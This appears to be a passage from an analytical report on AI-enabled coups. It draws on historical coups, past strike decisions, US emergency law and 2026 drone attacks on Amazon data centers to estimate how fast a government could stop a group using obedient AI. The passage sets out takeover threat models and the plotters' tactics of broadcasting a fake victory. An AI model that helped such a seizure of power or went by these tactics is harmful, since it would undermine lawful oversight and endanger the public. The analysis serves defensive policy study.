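| | Plotters win | Government wins |
|---|---|---|
| Officer joins the plotters | +2 (promotion) | −8 (prison) |
| Officer stays loyal | −2 (dismissal) | 0 |

If *p* is the officer's estimate of the plotters' chance of winning, joining is worth 2*p* − 8(1 − *p*) and staying loyal is worth −2*p*. Joining is better when *p* is above two-thirds. An officer who puts the plotters' chance at 60 percent stays loyal, but would join at 70 percent.

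If most officers have similar stakes, one convincing broadcast claiming victory could win over most of the army, whose support would make the claim true. Singh advises plotters to spend no airtime on their grievances and to insist that they have already won. He calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Senior officers are better at it because they have more contacts and more control over what others hear, which may be why their coups succeed more often.

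This supports the claim that the overt phase could be short. Plotters need a few hours in which most commanders think the outcome is settled, and they can get that without defeating the army or even reaching most of its bases. But an attempt that depends on what commanders believe can also fail within hours. If a president thought to be dead appears on television and officers' estimates fall from 70 to 60 percent, they change back.

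The theory has weaknesses. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that the data begin in 1950 and so miss important European and Asian coups. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites an attempt that failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. Loyalty seems to explain that outcome better than messaging. Edward Luttwak concedes in the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, the best-known manual on coups, that seizing "the radio station" no longer helps plotters much, because even a very small country may have a dozen stations and people get their news from social media.

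One of Orbach's counterexamples also bears on timing. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo. Some senior generals sympathized with them until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered the rising put down. The army then had clear authority and far more troops than the rebels, but ending the rising still took three days because the generals didn't want a battle in the middle of the capital.

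### Spain, Moscow and Seoul

The table gives approximate times for four attempts.

| Attempt | First open move | Turning point | Time from first move to turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1981 | 6:20 p.m., February 23 | The king's broadcast, 1:15 a.m. | 7 hours |
| Moscow, 1991 | Morning of August 19 | Plotters call off an assault, night of August 20–21 | Under 2 days |
| Turkey, 2016 | 10 p.m., July 15 | The president's video call, between midnight and 12:30 a.m. | 2 to 2.5 hours |
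| South Korea, 2024 | 10:30 p.m., December 3 | Parliament's vote, 1 a.m. | 2.5 hours |

All four coups in the table failed, so it shows how quickly a coup can fail. A successful coup may be just as quick, but its end is harder to date because no event marks when the last undecided commander gives in.

In Spain, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 Civil Guards into parliament and took its members hostage. A general in Valencia sent tanks into the streets, while most other regional commanders waited to see what would happen. King Juan Carlos spent the evening telephoning them, then appeared on television in uniform to oppose the coup. Tejero held out until about midday the next day, but by then the coup had no chance of succeeding. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes it as poorly executed, so a better-organized group might have used the seven hours before the broadcast to win over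 the waiting commanders.

In **Moscow**, senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and declared a state of emergency. In Orbach's summary of Singh's account, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side spread the story, much of it untrue, that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and canceled an attack on the parliament building at the last moment. Gorbachev was out of power for three days. That might have been enough time to organize a strike on data centers, but the coup lasted that long largely because the plotters hesitated.

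**South Korea** had the only self-coup of the four. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*, or 10:29 according to Links' *South Korea*. He sent special forces to occupy parliament and arrest leading politicians. Staff inside fought the soldiers while protesters gathered outside, and by 1:02 a.m. 190 of the 300 members had assembled. All 190, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law, and he lifted it a few hours later.

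Yoon had failed to win over his party's leaders beforehand, which Chin and Wright call very unusual. He did have loyalists in crucial military commands, and a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded, according to GIGA, a German research institute. ArcaMax reports that the soldiers in Seoul were also reluctant to attack the crowd. If they had kept legislators out of the building, the vote might not have happened, and the next people able to stop Yoon might have needed days instead of hours.

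### Turkey, 2016

The Turkish attempt is the closest of the four to an AI-enabled seizure of power that depends on data centers, because the plotters relied on a large fixed site and their opponents bombed it.

The Turkish state had some warning. Al-Monitor (2016) reports that Turkey's intelligence agency had information about a possible coup, and not for the first time, which may have made the warning easier to discount. *Aerial wars on the night of the coup attempt* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the General Staff closed the country's airspace to military jets at 7:05 p.m. on July 15, three hours before tanks appeared on the streets. The ban didn't stop the plotters, who controlled five air bases and ignored it. At about 9 p.m., officers at military headquarters tied up Hulusi Akar, the head of the armed forces, and threatened to kill him, according to the indictment reproduced in Alaturka's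 *Part II of indictment in Akinci Jet Base coup bid case*.

The coup plotters in Turkey moved openly at about 10 p.m., when fighter jets flew over Ankara and tanks blocked the bridges in Istanbul. The prime minister denounced an insurrection on live television about an hour later, according to Esen and Gumuscu (2017) in *Turkey*, or at 11:30, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Timeline of Turkey's failed coup attempt*. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had been on holiday at the coast, then spoke to a news channel by video call and asked people to fill the squares and airports. Esen and Gumuscu put the call just after midnight, and the Institute for the Study of War (2016) at about 12:30.

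Civilians reacted faster than the air force did. In one district of Ankara, officials of Erdoğan's party met within fifteen minutes of the first news and had contacted 105,000 members within half an hour. Crowds blocked the gate of the local army base, and its tanks never got out. Local authorities could also act without asking the defense ministry. In Istanbul alone, they used about 6,000 trucks and earthmovers to close roads, helipads and access to communications sites, and several towns parked construction equipment across the gates of military bases.

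Loyal officers also held the air operations center at Eskişehir, west of Ankara, and were carrying out orders the air force commander had given before the plotters seized him. This resembles pre-delegation, since his capture didn't cancel the orders. Between 11:30 p.m. and 2 a.m., eight transport planes left Kayseri to fetch commandos and other troops for the plotters. By 2 a.m. only one had landed where it was supposed to, partly because the center obstructed the landings. The reinforcements failed to arrive, and no bombing was needed to stop them.

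The plotters kept attacking. Daily Sabah (2017), citing court testimony, reports that one of their F-16s bombed the national satellite operator from 3:14 a.m. and parliament at 3:24. Many of the times for that night come from prosecutors and pro-government newspapers. They had reasons to slant the story of who organized the coup, but less reason to change the times of the bombings.

**The strike on Akıncı.** The plotters' air operation centered on Akıncı, a base about 50 kilometers northwest of Ankara. It is unclear when someone ordered an attack on the base. The War Zone's *The Harrowing Tale of Erdogan’s Aerial Escape to Istanbul* describes reports that F-16s took off from Eskişehir midway through the night to attack rebel aircraft and armor. The Aviationist's *All the details about the air ops and aerial battle over Turkey* (2016) dates the bombing of Akıncı's main runway to the early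 morning of July 16 and identifies the aircraft as probably F-4s, an older type of fighter.

If "early morning" means between 4 and 8 a.m., the bombs fell six to ten hours after the open move and roughly nine to thirteen hours after the General Staff closed the airspace. That is quick for a government that had to work out which of its own squadrons it could trust, but a group that needed only five hours to secure control would have done so before the bombs fell.

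By then the plotters had probably lost. BOOM's *Turkey struggles to make sense of a surreal failed coup d'état* says the coup had clearly failed by 5 a.m. The National Interest's *This Jet Kept Turkish President Erdogan in Power during a Coup Attempt* places the F-4 raid after civilians and loyal forces had overwhelmed rebel troops, though it notes that this account of the F-4 pilots' actions is disputed. The raid may have shortened the fighting, but the evidence doesn't show that it defeated the coup.

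Bombing the runway also did not stop aircraft that were already flying. A senior official quoted in Daily Sabah's *President Erdoğan risked death while landing in Istanbul* (2016) said the rebels kept their jets up through the night by refueling them from a tanker they had commandeered at another base. TRT World's *F-16s were aerially refueled 20 times during the failed coup* describes a tanker that supplied F-16s on a flight from 4:59 to 10:42 a.m. A heavier attack on Akıncı would also have endangered Akar and other captured commanders. Defence Blog's *Turkish Air Force changes name of main base in Ankara* reports that the plotters held them there until special forces freed them early that morning.

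### How close the Turkish plotters came

Turkey's failed coup does not show that modern coups are bound to fail. Stein (2016), in *Inside a Failed Coup and Turkey's Fragmented Military*, thinks the plotters nearly killed or captured Erdoğan, the prime minister and the intelligence chief, which seems to have been their main aim. Soldiers raided Erdoğan's hotel just after he left. Two rebel F-16s then harassed his plane on its way to Istanbul, and a former officer told Reuters that they locked their radars onto it. The Aviationist doubts that they had a real lock, and notes that the president's crew was using an airline call sign, so the pilots may have feared shooting down a passenger jet.

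Luttwak (2016), in *Why Turkey’s Coup d’État Failed*, blames the failure on two basic errors. The plotters didn't seize the head of government first, and they didn't immobilize the tanks, helicopters and jets of units outside the plot. The second error would do even more harm to a group with data centers to protect.

Singh's theory explains part of what happened in Turkey. Orbach presents the case as a problem for the theory, because the plotters seized a major television station and announced they were in charge, as Singh would have advised, and still lost. But Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that plotters must also shut down the stations they aren't using, and the Turkish plotters raided CNN Turk only after it had broadcast Erdoğan's call. They were also mostly colonels and brigadiers, whose coups Singh would expect to fail more often.

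Singh's claim that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup looks weaker. Esen and Gumuscu think the crowds broke the plotters' morale and may have persuaded cautious officers not to join. That still fits the broader idea that officers were trying to guess who would win and used the crowds as part of their evidence.

### Soldiers who hesitate and bases that can't be switched off

Human doubt affected the timing of all these attempts. The Soviet plotters lost two days to it, and some Turkish soldiers gave up their weapons rather than fire on civilians. If a group replaced its soldiers with obedient AI, the takeover might be faster than any coup on record. It would also be less likely to collapse because a president appeared on a phone screen. Someone would then have to stop it by force, so a strike could matter much more than the raid on Akıncı did.

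AI would not remove every cause of delay, though. The pilots who spared Erdoğan's plane may have been loyal to the plot but unsure what they were looking at, and an autonomous aircraft could face the same problem.

The larger difference is that none of the four groups depended on a distant facility whose loss would have disarmed it. The tank crews in Istanbul still had their tanks after Akıncı's runway was destroyed. A group whose robots needed constant instructions from three data centers could lose its whole army within minutes if a strike stopped all three. If the robots carried their own chips, they could keep operating after the strike, much as rebel jets in Turkey could stay in the air for hours without a usable runway at home.

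Many AI-enabled coups might still need some human commanders to cooperate or stand aside. A strike would also give those officers evidence about who was winning. In the invented example above, losing one big data center would change their minds if it lowered their estimate of the group's chances from 70 to 60 percent, even if the group had plenty of compute left. A strike that visibly failed could bring undecided officers over to the group.

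## What past decisions to use force show about delay

Turkey's government bombed Akıncı within hours, but by then rebel jets had attacked parliament, so nobody doubted that there was a coup. A government that wanted to stop an AI-enabled coup earlier would have less evidence to act on. Past decisions to use force have taken from about an hour and a half to several years. The table breaks down three of them and adds the American procedure for answering a nuclear attack, which no president has had to use.

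The times for Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel destroyed in 1981, come mainly from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012). Those for Al Kibar, a Syrian reactor, come from Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012) and Wertman's *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (2022). Makovsky and Wertman both interviewed officials involved. The 9/11 Commission reconstructed the response to the hijackings of September 11, 2001 from tapes, logs and radar data.

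| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Almost none, since France agreed to the sale in 1975 | About 5 years to approval (October 1980), then 7 to 8 months to the final order (June 5, 1981) | 100 minutes from take-off to bombs (4:55 to 6:35 p.m., June 7, Iraqi time) |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | Suspicion in summer 2006, proof in early March 2007 | About 6 months (March 8 or 13 to September 5) | 1 to 2 hours (bombs between 12:40 and 12:53 a.m., September 6) |
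| Hijackings, 2001 | 24 minutes (first takeover about 8:14, military told 8:37:52) | 92 to 97 minutes (authority to shoot between 10:10 and 10:15) | 16 to 21 minutes to reach air defense commanders (10:31), who never told the pilots |
| Nuclear attack on the United States | Minutes | Less than 10 minutes | Minutes to launch |

The flights to the two reactors were short, but Israel had prepared for them long in advance. Planning for the Osirak strike began in 1978, and the pilots trained for months. A government that first considered striking a data center after a coup had begun would need time for some of that preparation as well as for the strike itself.

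### Two reactors

Before bombing Osirak, Israel tried to stop the project through diplomacy, a media campaign, sabotage and assassination, according to the Arms Control Association. Israel also lacked suitable aircraft until American F-16s began arriving in July 1980, because most of its planes couldn't carry a full bomb load to Osirak without refueling.

Prime Minister Menachem Begin won approval for a raid that October. Some ministers thought it would damage relations with the United States, according to Time's *Attack*. About half of those who spoke in the cabinet's discussions opposed the raid, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*. The opponents also feared that it would lead to war, an embargo and the destruction of Israel's own reactor.

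Begin then called off a strike planned for May 17 because Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, asked him to wait for the French election. The likely winner, François Mitterrand, had promised Peres that he would remove the reactor's military potential, but once in office he felt bound by the contract. Meanwhile, the plan was leaking, and Time reports that a former defense minister told an opposition politician about it on May 22. New intelligence also suggested that Iraq could start the reactor in early July, after which bombing it might spread fallout over Baghdad.

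Begin also faced an election. He trailed Peres in the polls and believed Peres would be reluctant to attack, so he expected the next prime minister not to order the strike. A window of vulnerability can close through such a change of leadership, even without a coup.

Israel deliberated for five years without settling whether the Osiraq reactor was a real danger. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium for a bomb. Begin ordered the strike when time was running out, although doubts about the danger remained.

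The evidence about Al Kibar was much better, at least after March 2007. Israeli military intelligence had noticed a suspicious building in the Syrian desert the previous summer, but the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Syria could not build a reactor. Then Mossad agents in Vienna copied photographs from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief. The pictures showed the inside of a reactor much like one in North Korea.

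Prime Minister Ehud Olmert told Ynet, in *Olmert*, that he immediately decided to bomb Syria's reactor. Barak (2022), in *When Israel Struck Syria's Reactor*, recalls giving the same answer on the spot in late April, before he became defense minister. The men who would order the strike agreed on it early, but Israel still waited until September.

Israel spent part of that time asking the United States to attack instead. President George W. Bush, whose intelligence agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons, told the agencies, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure." The CIA could think of no other use for the building. But it hadn't found a plant to extract plutonium or any work on a warhead, so it reported only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons program. On July 13, nearly three months after Israel first told Washington about the building, Bush declined to attack.

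If we predict decision delay only from cases that ended in strikes, leaders will seem more decisive than they are, because we will have left out governments that, like Bush's, looked at the evidence and never struck.

The other reason for waiting was fear of war. Israel had fought a damaging war with Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia, in 2006, and Syria had missiles. The planners settled on a small raid that Israel wouldn't acknowledge, so that Syria's president could pretend nothing important had happened. Barak wanted more time to prepare for retaliation. Some colleagues suspected him of waiting for Olmert to lose power so he could take the credit himself.

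On September 4 the Israeli embassy in Washington reported that an American journalist was asking about a Syrian reactor. The cabinet approved a strike the next day, and Israel bombed the reactor soon after midnight. With a plan ready and the secret about to break, Israel's leaders needed less than two days to act. The six months before that therefore show how long they thought they could safely wait.

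In the invented cases from the opening section, the government had just under 22 days to decide when the preparation was visible and just under two days when it was hidden. A government that took as long as Israel did after March would be too late in both cases, but one that moved as quickly as Israel did after the journalist's inquiry might act in time even in the second.

### The shoot-down order of September 11

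Before the 2001 attacks, the military understood that only the president or the secretary of defense could order it to shoot down an airliner. To get even a military escort for a hijacked plane, controllers had to tell their supervisors, who told the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which asked the Pentagon, which asked the defense secretary's office. The order then went down through NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace. The procedure was designed for hijackings in which there was time for these steps and the hijackers wanted to land.

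Air traffic controllers in Boston knew at 8:25 that hijackers had taken American Airlines Flight 11. They skipped the standard procedure and called NORAD's northeastern sector directly, which gave the military nine minutes' warning before the plane hit the World Trade Center. That was the most warning it got for any of the four hijackings.

On United Airlines Flight 93, the last of the four planes hijacked on September 11, time was lost waiting for officials to decide whether to ask the military for help. Hijackers took over the plane at about 9:28, and FAA headquarters knew by 9:34. Two minutes later, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The FAA's command center told them that people well above them had to decide. At 9:49 the command center raised the question again, and an official at headquarters replied that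 everybody had just left the room. Nobody at headquarters asked the military for help with the flight. It crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, 125 miles from Washington, after the passengers fought back.

On September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney authorized fighters to attack United 93 at some time between 10:10 and 10:15, when the plane had already crashed. His chief of staff said the decision took "about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing." Almost all of the delay came before the request reached someone with the authority to approve it.

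The order reached the northeastern sector at 10:31. The 9/11 Commission estimates that without the passengers' revolt the plane would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, so the order would have come at least eight minutes too late. An earlier order wouldn't have helped much either, because the sector's officers weren't sure how the pilots should carry it out and didn't pass it on.

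False reports made matters worse. The sector sent fighters from Virginia to intercept American 11 more than half an hour after it had crashed. At about 10:30, people in the White House shelter received a report of another hijacked plane only 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to attack. The aircraft was a medical helicopter. A faster chain of command might have stopped a hijacked airliner, but it might also have killed the helicopter's crew if the pilots hadn't first identified it by sight.

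Officials with less drastic powers acted earlier. The FAA's command center stopped takeoffs across the country at 9:25, while executives at headquarters were still discussing it. At 9:42 its operations manager ordered every aircraft to land, which nobody had ever done, and about 4,500 landed safely. If the order had been a mistake, the planes could have taken off again, just as power could be restored to a data center if it had been cut by mistake.

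One group of pilots did get permission to shoot. From 10:42, a general at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, sent up fighters with orders that let the lead pilot decide whether to fire. This pre-delegation was improvised during the crisis by telephone with the Secret Service. It meant that two sets of armed aircraft were circling the capital under different rules. Bush and Cheney didn't know the Andrews fighters had taken off, and there is no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew either.

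### Ten minutes for a nuclear decision

A missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine nearer the coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Detecting the attack and carrying out a response take up part of that time. The *Defense Primer* (2024) says analysts expect the president to have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose.

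The decision can be this short because the government has prepared everything else in advance. Satellites and radars watch for launches around the clock. They are part of a command and communications network of 250 systems, by one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The military has already drafted and rehearsed the options, so the president only has to pick one. Crews stand ready to launch within minutes.

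Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a rule that the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces to a 1948 policy. The president does not need a vote of Congress or the cabinet first.

Deciding quickly is risky because a president with ten minutes might launch nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, points out that the president may also "ride out" an attack, because enough American weapons would survive to retaliate later. Under another proposal, the president would decide during the attack but tell the military to wait until a set hour before acting. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt this proposal because it might weaken deterrence.

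None of this is full pre-delegation, because a person still has to decide after the warning arrives. These arrangements would also be hard to copy as a defense against a coup, because a satellite can detect the heat of a missile launch, but no instrument can detect that an AI has begun taking orders from the wrong person. Giving one person sole authority also wouldn't help if that person were plotting the coup.

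### What shortens a decision

Certainty alone doesn't produce a quick decision. When the second plane hit at 9:03 on September 11, White House staff understood that the country was under attack, but more than an hour passed before anyone authorized pilots to shoot. They had no plan for using force against airliners and no quick way to reach the people with authority. By the summer of 2007, Israel had good evidence that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. It also had a plan and clear authority to strike, but hesitated mainly because Syria might hit back. Fear of starting a war is a weaker reason to wait once enemy missiles are in the air, which is partly why nuclear planners can expect a decision in minutes.

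The overt phase of an AI-enabled coup might resemble September 11. If armed drones were killing officials in the capital, few people would doubt that there was an emergency, and taking an hour and a half to decide would still leave ample time to act during a three-day takeover. The preparation phase would look more like the period before the Osirak strike, with years of argument about what a large, expensive facility was for.

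An hour and a half is probably optimistic, though. On September 11, Bush's calls to Washington kept dropping and officials couldn't find the FAA's secure telephone numbers, even though the hijackers caused neither problem. Plotters with superhuman hacking tools could cause such failures deliberately, and they would have good reason to kill or impersonate the people whose approval a strike required.

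### A data center on home soil

An American government facing the head of an American company wouldn't have to fear foreign retaliation, which was Israel's main reason for holding back. It could also start with a mild measure, such as ordering the company to switch off its machines or sending in the police, while still debating harsher ones.

Investigators would usually need a search warrant to enter a data center. A federal judge can approve one by telephone if they show probable cause, and police can enter without one if waiting would endanger lives. Plotting to overthrow the government by force is a federal crime, seditious conspiracy. But buying chips is legal, and as far as anyone knows, training an AI to obey its owner is legal too, so investigators might have to wait for evidence of hacking or illegal weapons.

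Using soldiers is harder because the Posse Comitatus Act generally bars federal troops from enforcing the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The main exception, the Insurrection Act, lets a president use the armed forces when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The president must also issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. This takes little time, but it would warn the plotters, who could then start copying their model elsewhere.

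Courts have traditionally given presidents wide latitude under the Insurrection Act. The act would fit a company whose robots were fighting off the police, but it would be a strained basis for bombing a data center whose owner hadn't yet obstructed anything. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets a president close some communications facilities in wartime and certain emergencies, but Congress wrote it with radio and telephone networks in mind, and no court has decided whether it covers an AI data center.

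A president who acted without clear authority might lose in court, but probably not in time to affect the coup. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to keep a labor dispute from stopping production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later, and the owners got their mills back. A court could also return a data center that police had occupied, but it couldn't restore one that the air force had bombed, so government lawyers would probably approve an occupation much sooner than a bombing.

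Governors command the state police and usually the state's National Guard, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts neither while they work for the state. Texas law also lets the governor commandeer private property, with compensation, to cope with a disaster. A governor could use these powers if the federal government had lost its leaders.

They are less useful against a president. The Insurrection Act lets the president decide whether to use troops, even when the president is the one under suspicion, and a president can take command of the Guard from a governor. The fastest lawful remedy may be the Twenty-Fifth Amendment. If the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare in writing that the president is unable to do the job, the vice president takes over immediately and could order a strike within the hour. But the drafters were thinking mainly of illness, and the president could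 dispute the declaration. Pilots might then receive opposite orders from two people claiming to be in charge.

Companies often rent computing power, so a raid could also hit a data center owner who knew nothing of the plot and whose other customers included hospitals. An owner who believed the government's account could turn off the plotters' machines. But the owner might suspect, perhaps correctly, that the government was inventing a coup to destroy a rival company, and would then call a lawyer.

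Ambiguous evidence would probably cause the most delay. The CIA could identify Al Kibar as a reactor but couldn't find the rest of a weapons program, and its "low confidence" that one existed made it politically impossible for Bush to attack. Investigators at a data center could be in the same position if they could prove that it was running an extremely capable AI but couldn't prove whom the AI would obey.

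### Authority granted in advance

The American military already has a limited form of pre-delegation for domestic emergencies. Under Defense Department policy, commanders who can't get the president's authorization in time may act temporarily to quell a large, unexpected civil disturbance that local authorities can't control. A base commander might rely on this policy to fight drones attacking a nearby city, but would find it much harder to justify bombing a data center two states away.

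A better rule would give officials more advance authority for actions whose mistakes are easier to undo. As an invented example, suppose a mistaken one-day power cut does 1 unit of harm, a mistaken bombing does 500 and a successful coup does 1,000, and that either measure would stop the coup. If *p* is the probability that the plot is real, acting is worthwhile when 1,000*p* is greater than the harm of a mistake multiplied by (1 − *p*). Officials should then bomb only if they think the plot is at least 33 percent likely to be real, but cut the power at about 0.1 percent.

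In practice, 0.1 percent would be far too low, because officials who acted on every such suspicion would keep shutting down innocent companies. Still, the gap between the two thresholds is a reason to assign the two decisions to different officials. A governor or a regional commander could have standing permission to cut a site's power for a day if, for example, armed drones had attacked the capital and nobody could reach the president or a lawful successor. Permission to bomb could stay with national leaders, who would have that day to look for better evidence. Cutting power would achieve little at a site with its own power plant, so the plan for those sites would need to include sending in police or the National Guard.

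Written permission to cut the power wouldn't be enough, as the officers who received Cheney's order on September 11 found. The utility's staff would need to know which switches to open, which callers to trust and what to do if a second caller countermanded the first. They would have to practice the shutdown and keep the details from anyone who might use them to cut power to the data centers of companies obstructing a seizure of power.

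## What a war and a simulation show about strikes on data centers

After a government decides to strike, the attack may still come too late or do too little damage. The best evidence on both risks comes from 2026. In March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, the first known wartime attack on a major cloud company's buildings. A simulation from the same year estimated what much larger attacks would do to American and Chinese AI development.

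### Thirty hours into the war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on the morning of February 28, 2026, and Iran began firing at the United Arab Emirates almost immediately. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* puts the first day's total at 137 missiles and 209 drones. The first Amazon site caught fire the next afternoon. In the table, the start of the war comes from a Reuters timeline published by AL-Monitor (2026). The other times come from Amazon's notices, as copied by the outage trackers Pingoru, in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), and IsDown, in *Increased Error Rates* (2026).

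| Event | Time (UTC) | Hours into the war |
|---|---|---|
| American strikes begin | 6:15 a.m., February 28 | 0 |
| A drone hits an Amazon site in the UAE | About 12:30 p.m., March 1 | 30 |
| Amazon reports trouble at a second UAE site and one in Bahrain | About 6 a.m., March 2 | 48 |
| Amazon says drones caused the damage | About 12:20 a.m., March 3 | 66 |

The 30 hours can't be divided into time to decide and time to carry out the strike, because Iran hasn't said when it chose the target. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards later said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The Guards may have had Amazon's buildings on a target list for years.

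The American attack gives a cleaner measurement of how long it takes to carry out a strike order. President Trump's final order reached the military at 3:38 p.m. in Washington on February 27, and the strikes began nine hours and 37 minutes later, at 1:15 a.m. That is close to the half day that the opening section assumed for the hidden case. The delay might have been shorter if the Americans had not timed their attack to follow an Israeli one, apparently the strike on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, so a large air force that is ready to fight can attack many data centers in a day.

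Preparation took much longer. Lopez (2026), in *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, reports that the military spent 30 days moving ships, aircraft and munitions into the region, after months and in some cases years of planning. A government surprised by a coup would have only the aircraft that were already armed and any target list that had already been drawn up.

The Israeli strike killed Khamenei on the first day, and several top commanders also died, yet Iran still hit the data centers afterward. Iran's foreign minister told Al Jazeera that military units were acting on "general instructions given to them in advance" (The National, 2026), which would be pre-delegation. Middle East Forum doubts that the units were acting alone, because the first day's barrage was so large and well coordinated, but a plan written beforehand could also produce such a barrage. Either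 way, killing the head of state didn't prevent the strikes. This is some evidence against the ending of Forethought's drone-army example, in which a company head wins by attacking officials in the capital.

But the case is weak evidence of how long leaders at peace would take to decide. Tehran was already being bombed, so Iran didn't risk starting a war by hitting an Amazon building, and its leaders didn't have to establish whether the threat was real. A government that suspected a coup would face both problems, and it might also have to bomb its own territory.

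### What failed and what kept running

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, groups of one or more data centers that are meant to fail independently. The UAE region has three. When the first drone started a fire in one of them, the fire department shut off both the outside power and the generators while putting it out, so backup power couldn't keep the zone running even if the drone hadn't damaged it.

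Amazon designed its main storage service to survive the loss of any one zone, and it did so for about 18 hours, until a second zone lost power. Customers then had great difficulty storing or retrieving data, and the website they use to manage their machines stopped working. Programs already running in the third zone mostly continued, but nobody could start new ones there. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) counted at least 25 services disrupted and 34 degraded.

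In Bahrain, the drone landed near an Amazon building without hitting it, according to Fortune (2026), and one zone lost power. Pingoru's copy of the Bahrain notices shows that machines in the other zones kept running.

A group with three data centers might have a similar experience. Losing one could make little difference, but losing two could cause trouble at the third because the sites shared systems. Even then, copies of the AI already running there would probably keep running. A group that expected a strike could also prepare its sites to work alone, though this would make them somewhat less efficient.

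These were ordinary cloud data centers. A frontier AI site's liquid cooling leaves operators less time to react if something breaks, but the site may have many buildings, so one drone would be less likely to shut down the whole site.

### From several hours to never

Amazon first estimated that reconnecting the burned UAE zone would take several hours. A day later, with two zones down, it expected repairs to take at least a day. On September 15, more than six months after the strikes, it said it could not recover data and resources held only in one UAE zone or only in the Bahrain region. Bahrain had gone completely offline only in April, after a second zone there failed (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*), so the drone in March didn't cause the whole loss.

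In September, Amazon was still working on the other two zones in the UAE, including the one that had operated normally in early March, and replacing damaged infrastructure. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) goes further than Amazon's statements about data by saying that the company couldn't restart the affected sites.

The case supports the claim that cheap weapons can put a data center out of use for months. Previously, the evidence was largely informal estimates like those Harris and Harris collected. A determined owner may be able to restart a data center sooner than Amazon could. Amazon's repair crews were working in a war zone, and the company could serve its customers from other continents. Plotters whose lives depended on a data center would take more risks to restart it.

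Most of Amazon's customers had resumed work elsewhere by September, using backups or data they had managed to copy out. A group that had copied its AI's weights to other machines could do the same.

### A simulation of larger attacks

Stopping a superpower's AI program would take far more than three hits. The 2026 simulation estimates how much time an attacker would gain, to test whether MAIM's threat of sabotage could restrain a determined country.

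The simulation starts with the effective compute needed to train a future AI, such as a superintelligence. It then projects how many chips the United States and China will have, using a forecast of worldwide growth and Epoch AI's data on large clusters. China's projected share of the world's compute falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the date of the attack. The AI Futures Project's model supplies the resulting pace of software progress. Finally, the simulation removes some of a country's chips and calculates how much later that country could train the AI.

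| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The largest data centers, or the chip supply chain, but not both | Little delay from hitting data centers. Hitting the supply chain early gains nearly ten times as much |
| Medium | Both | A similar maximum delay, but attacks made later still work |
| Maximal | Both, then 90 percent of the new compute each month | Much longer delays |

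Even destroying 90 percent of a country's current compute gains little time, because the country soon has far more new chips than it lost. Suppose its stock would triple every year without an attack (an invented figure), and the attack doesn't slow production. If the attack cuts the stock from 100 units of compute to 10, the country is back to 100 after about seven months. After a year it has 210 units instead of 300.

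In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence would delay it by three years at most. To delay it by years, an attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, each of which might contain several buildings and power connections that needed separate strikes. The simulation suggests that China's prospects are especially poor, because it would have more targets to hit, its forces would be less able to reach them, and it depends on chips from the supply chain it would be bombing.

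Attacking early works best because there are fewer targets and the supply chain still matters. But early on, leaders also have the least evidence that they need to attack, as Israel found with Osirak.

The defending government can also recover much of the loss by giving the surviving chips to one project. The simulation assumes that the leading company receives nine-tenths of them and uses them all for AI research. Before the attack, customers had been using 37 percent of its compute. Suppose the company owned 20 of the country's 100 units of compute, so that 12.6 went to research. If the attack destroys 90 units, the company gets 9 of the remaining 10 and loses only 29 percent of its research compute. If the attack destroys 50, the company gets 45, more than three times what it had before, so a limited attack could speed up the project it targets.

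The simulation may underestimate the delay because it assumes that construction continues on schedule. Investors might refuse to pay for a building that an enemy seems likely to bomb, although a frightened government could pay instead. The results also depend on a contested model of how compute contributes to better software, so the three-year limit is approximate.

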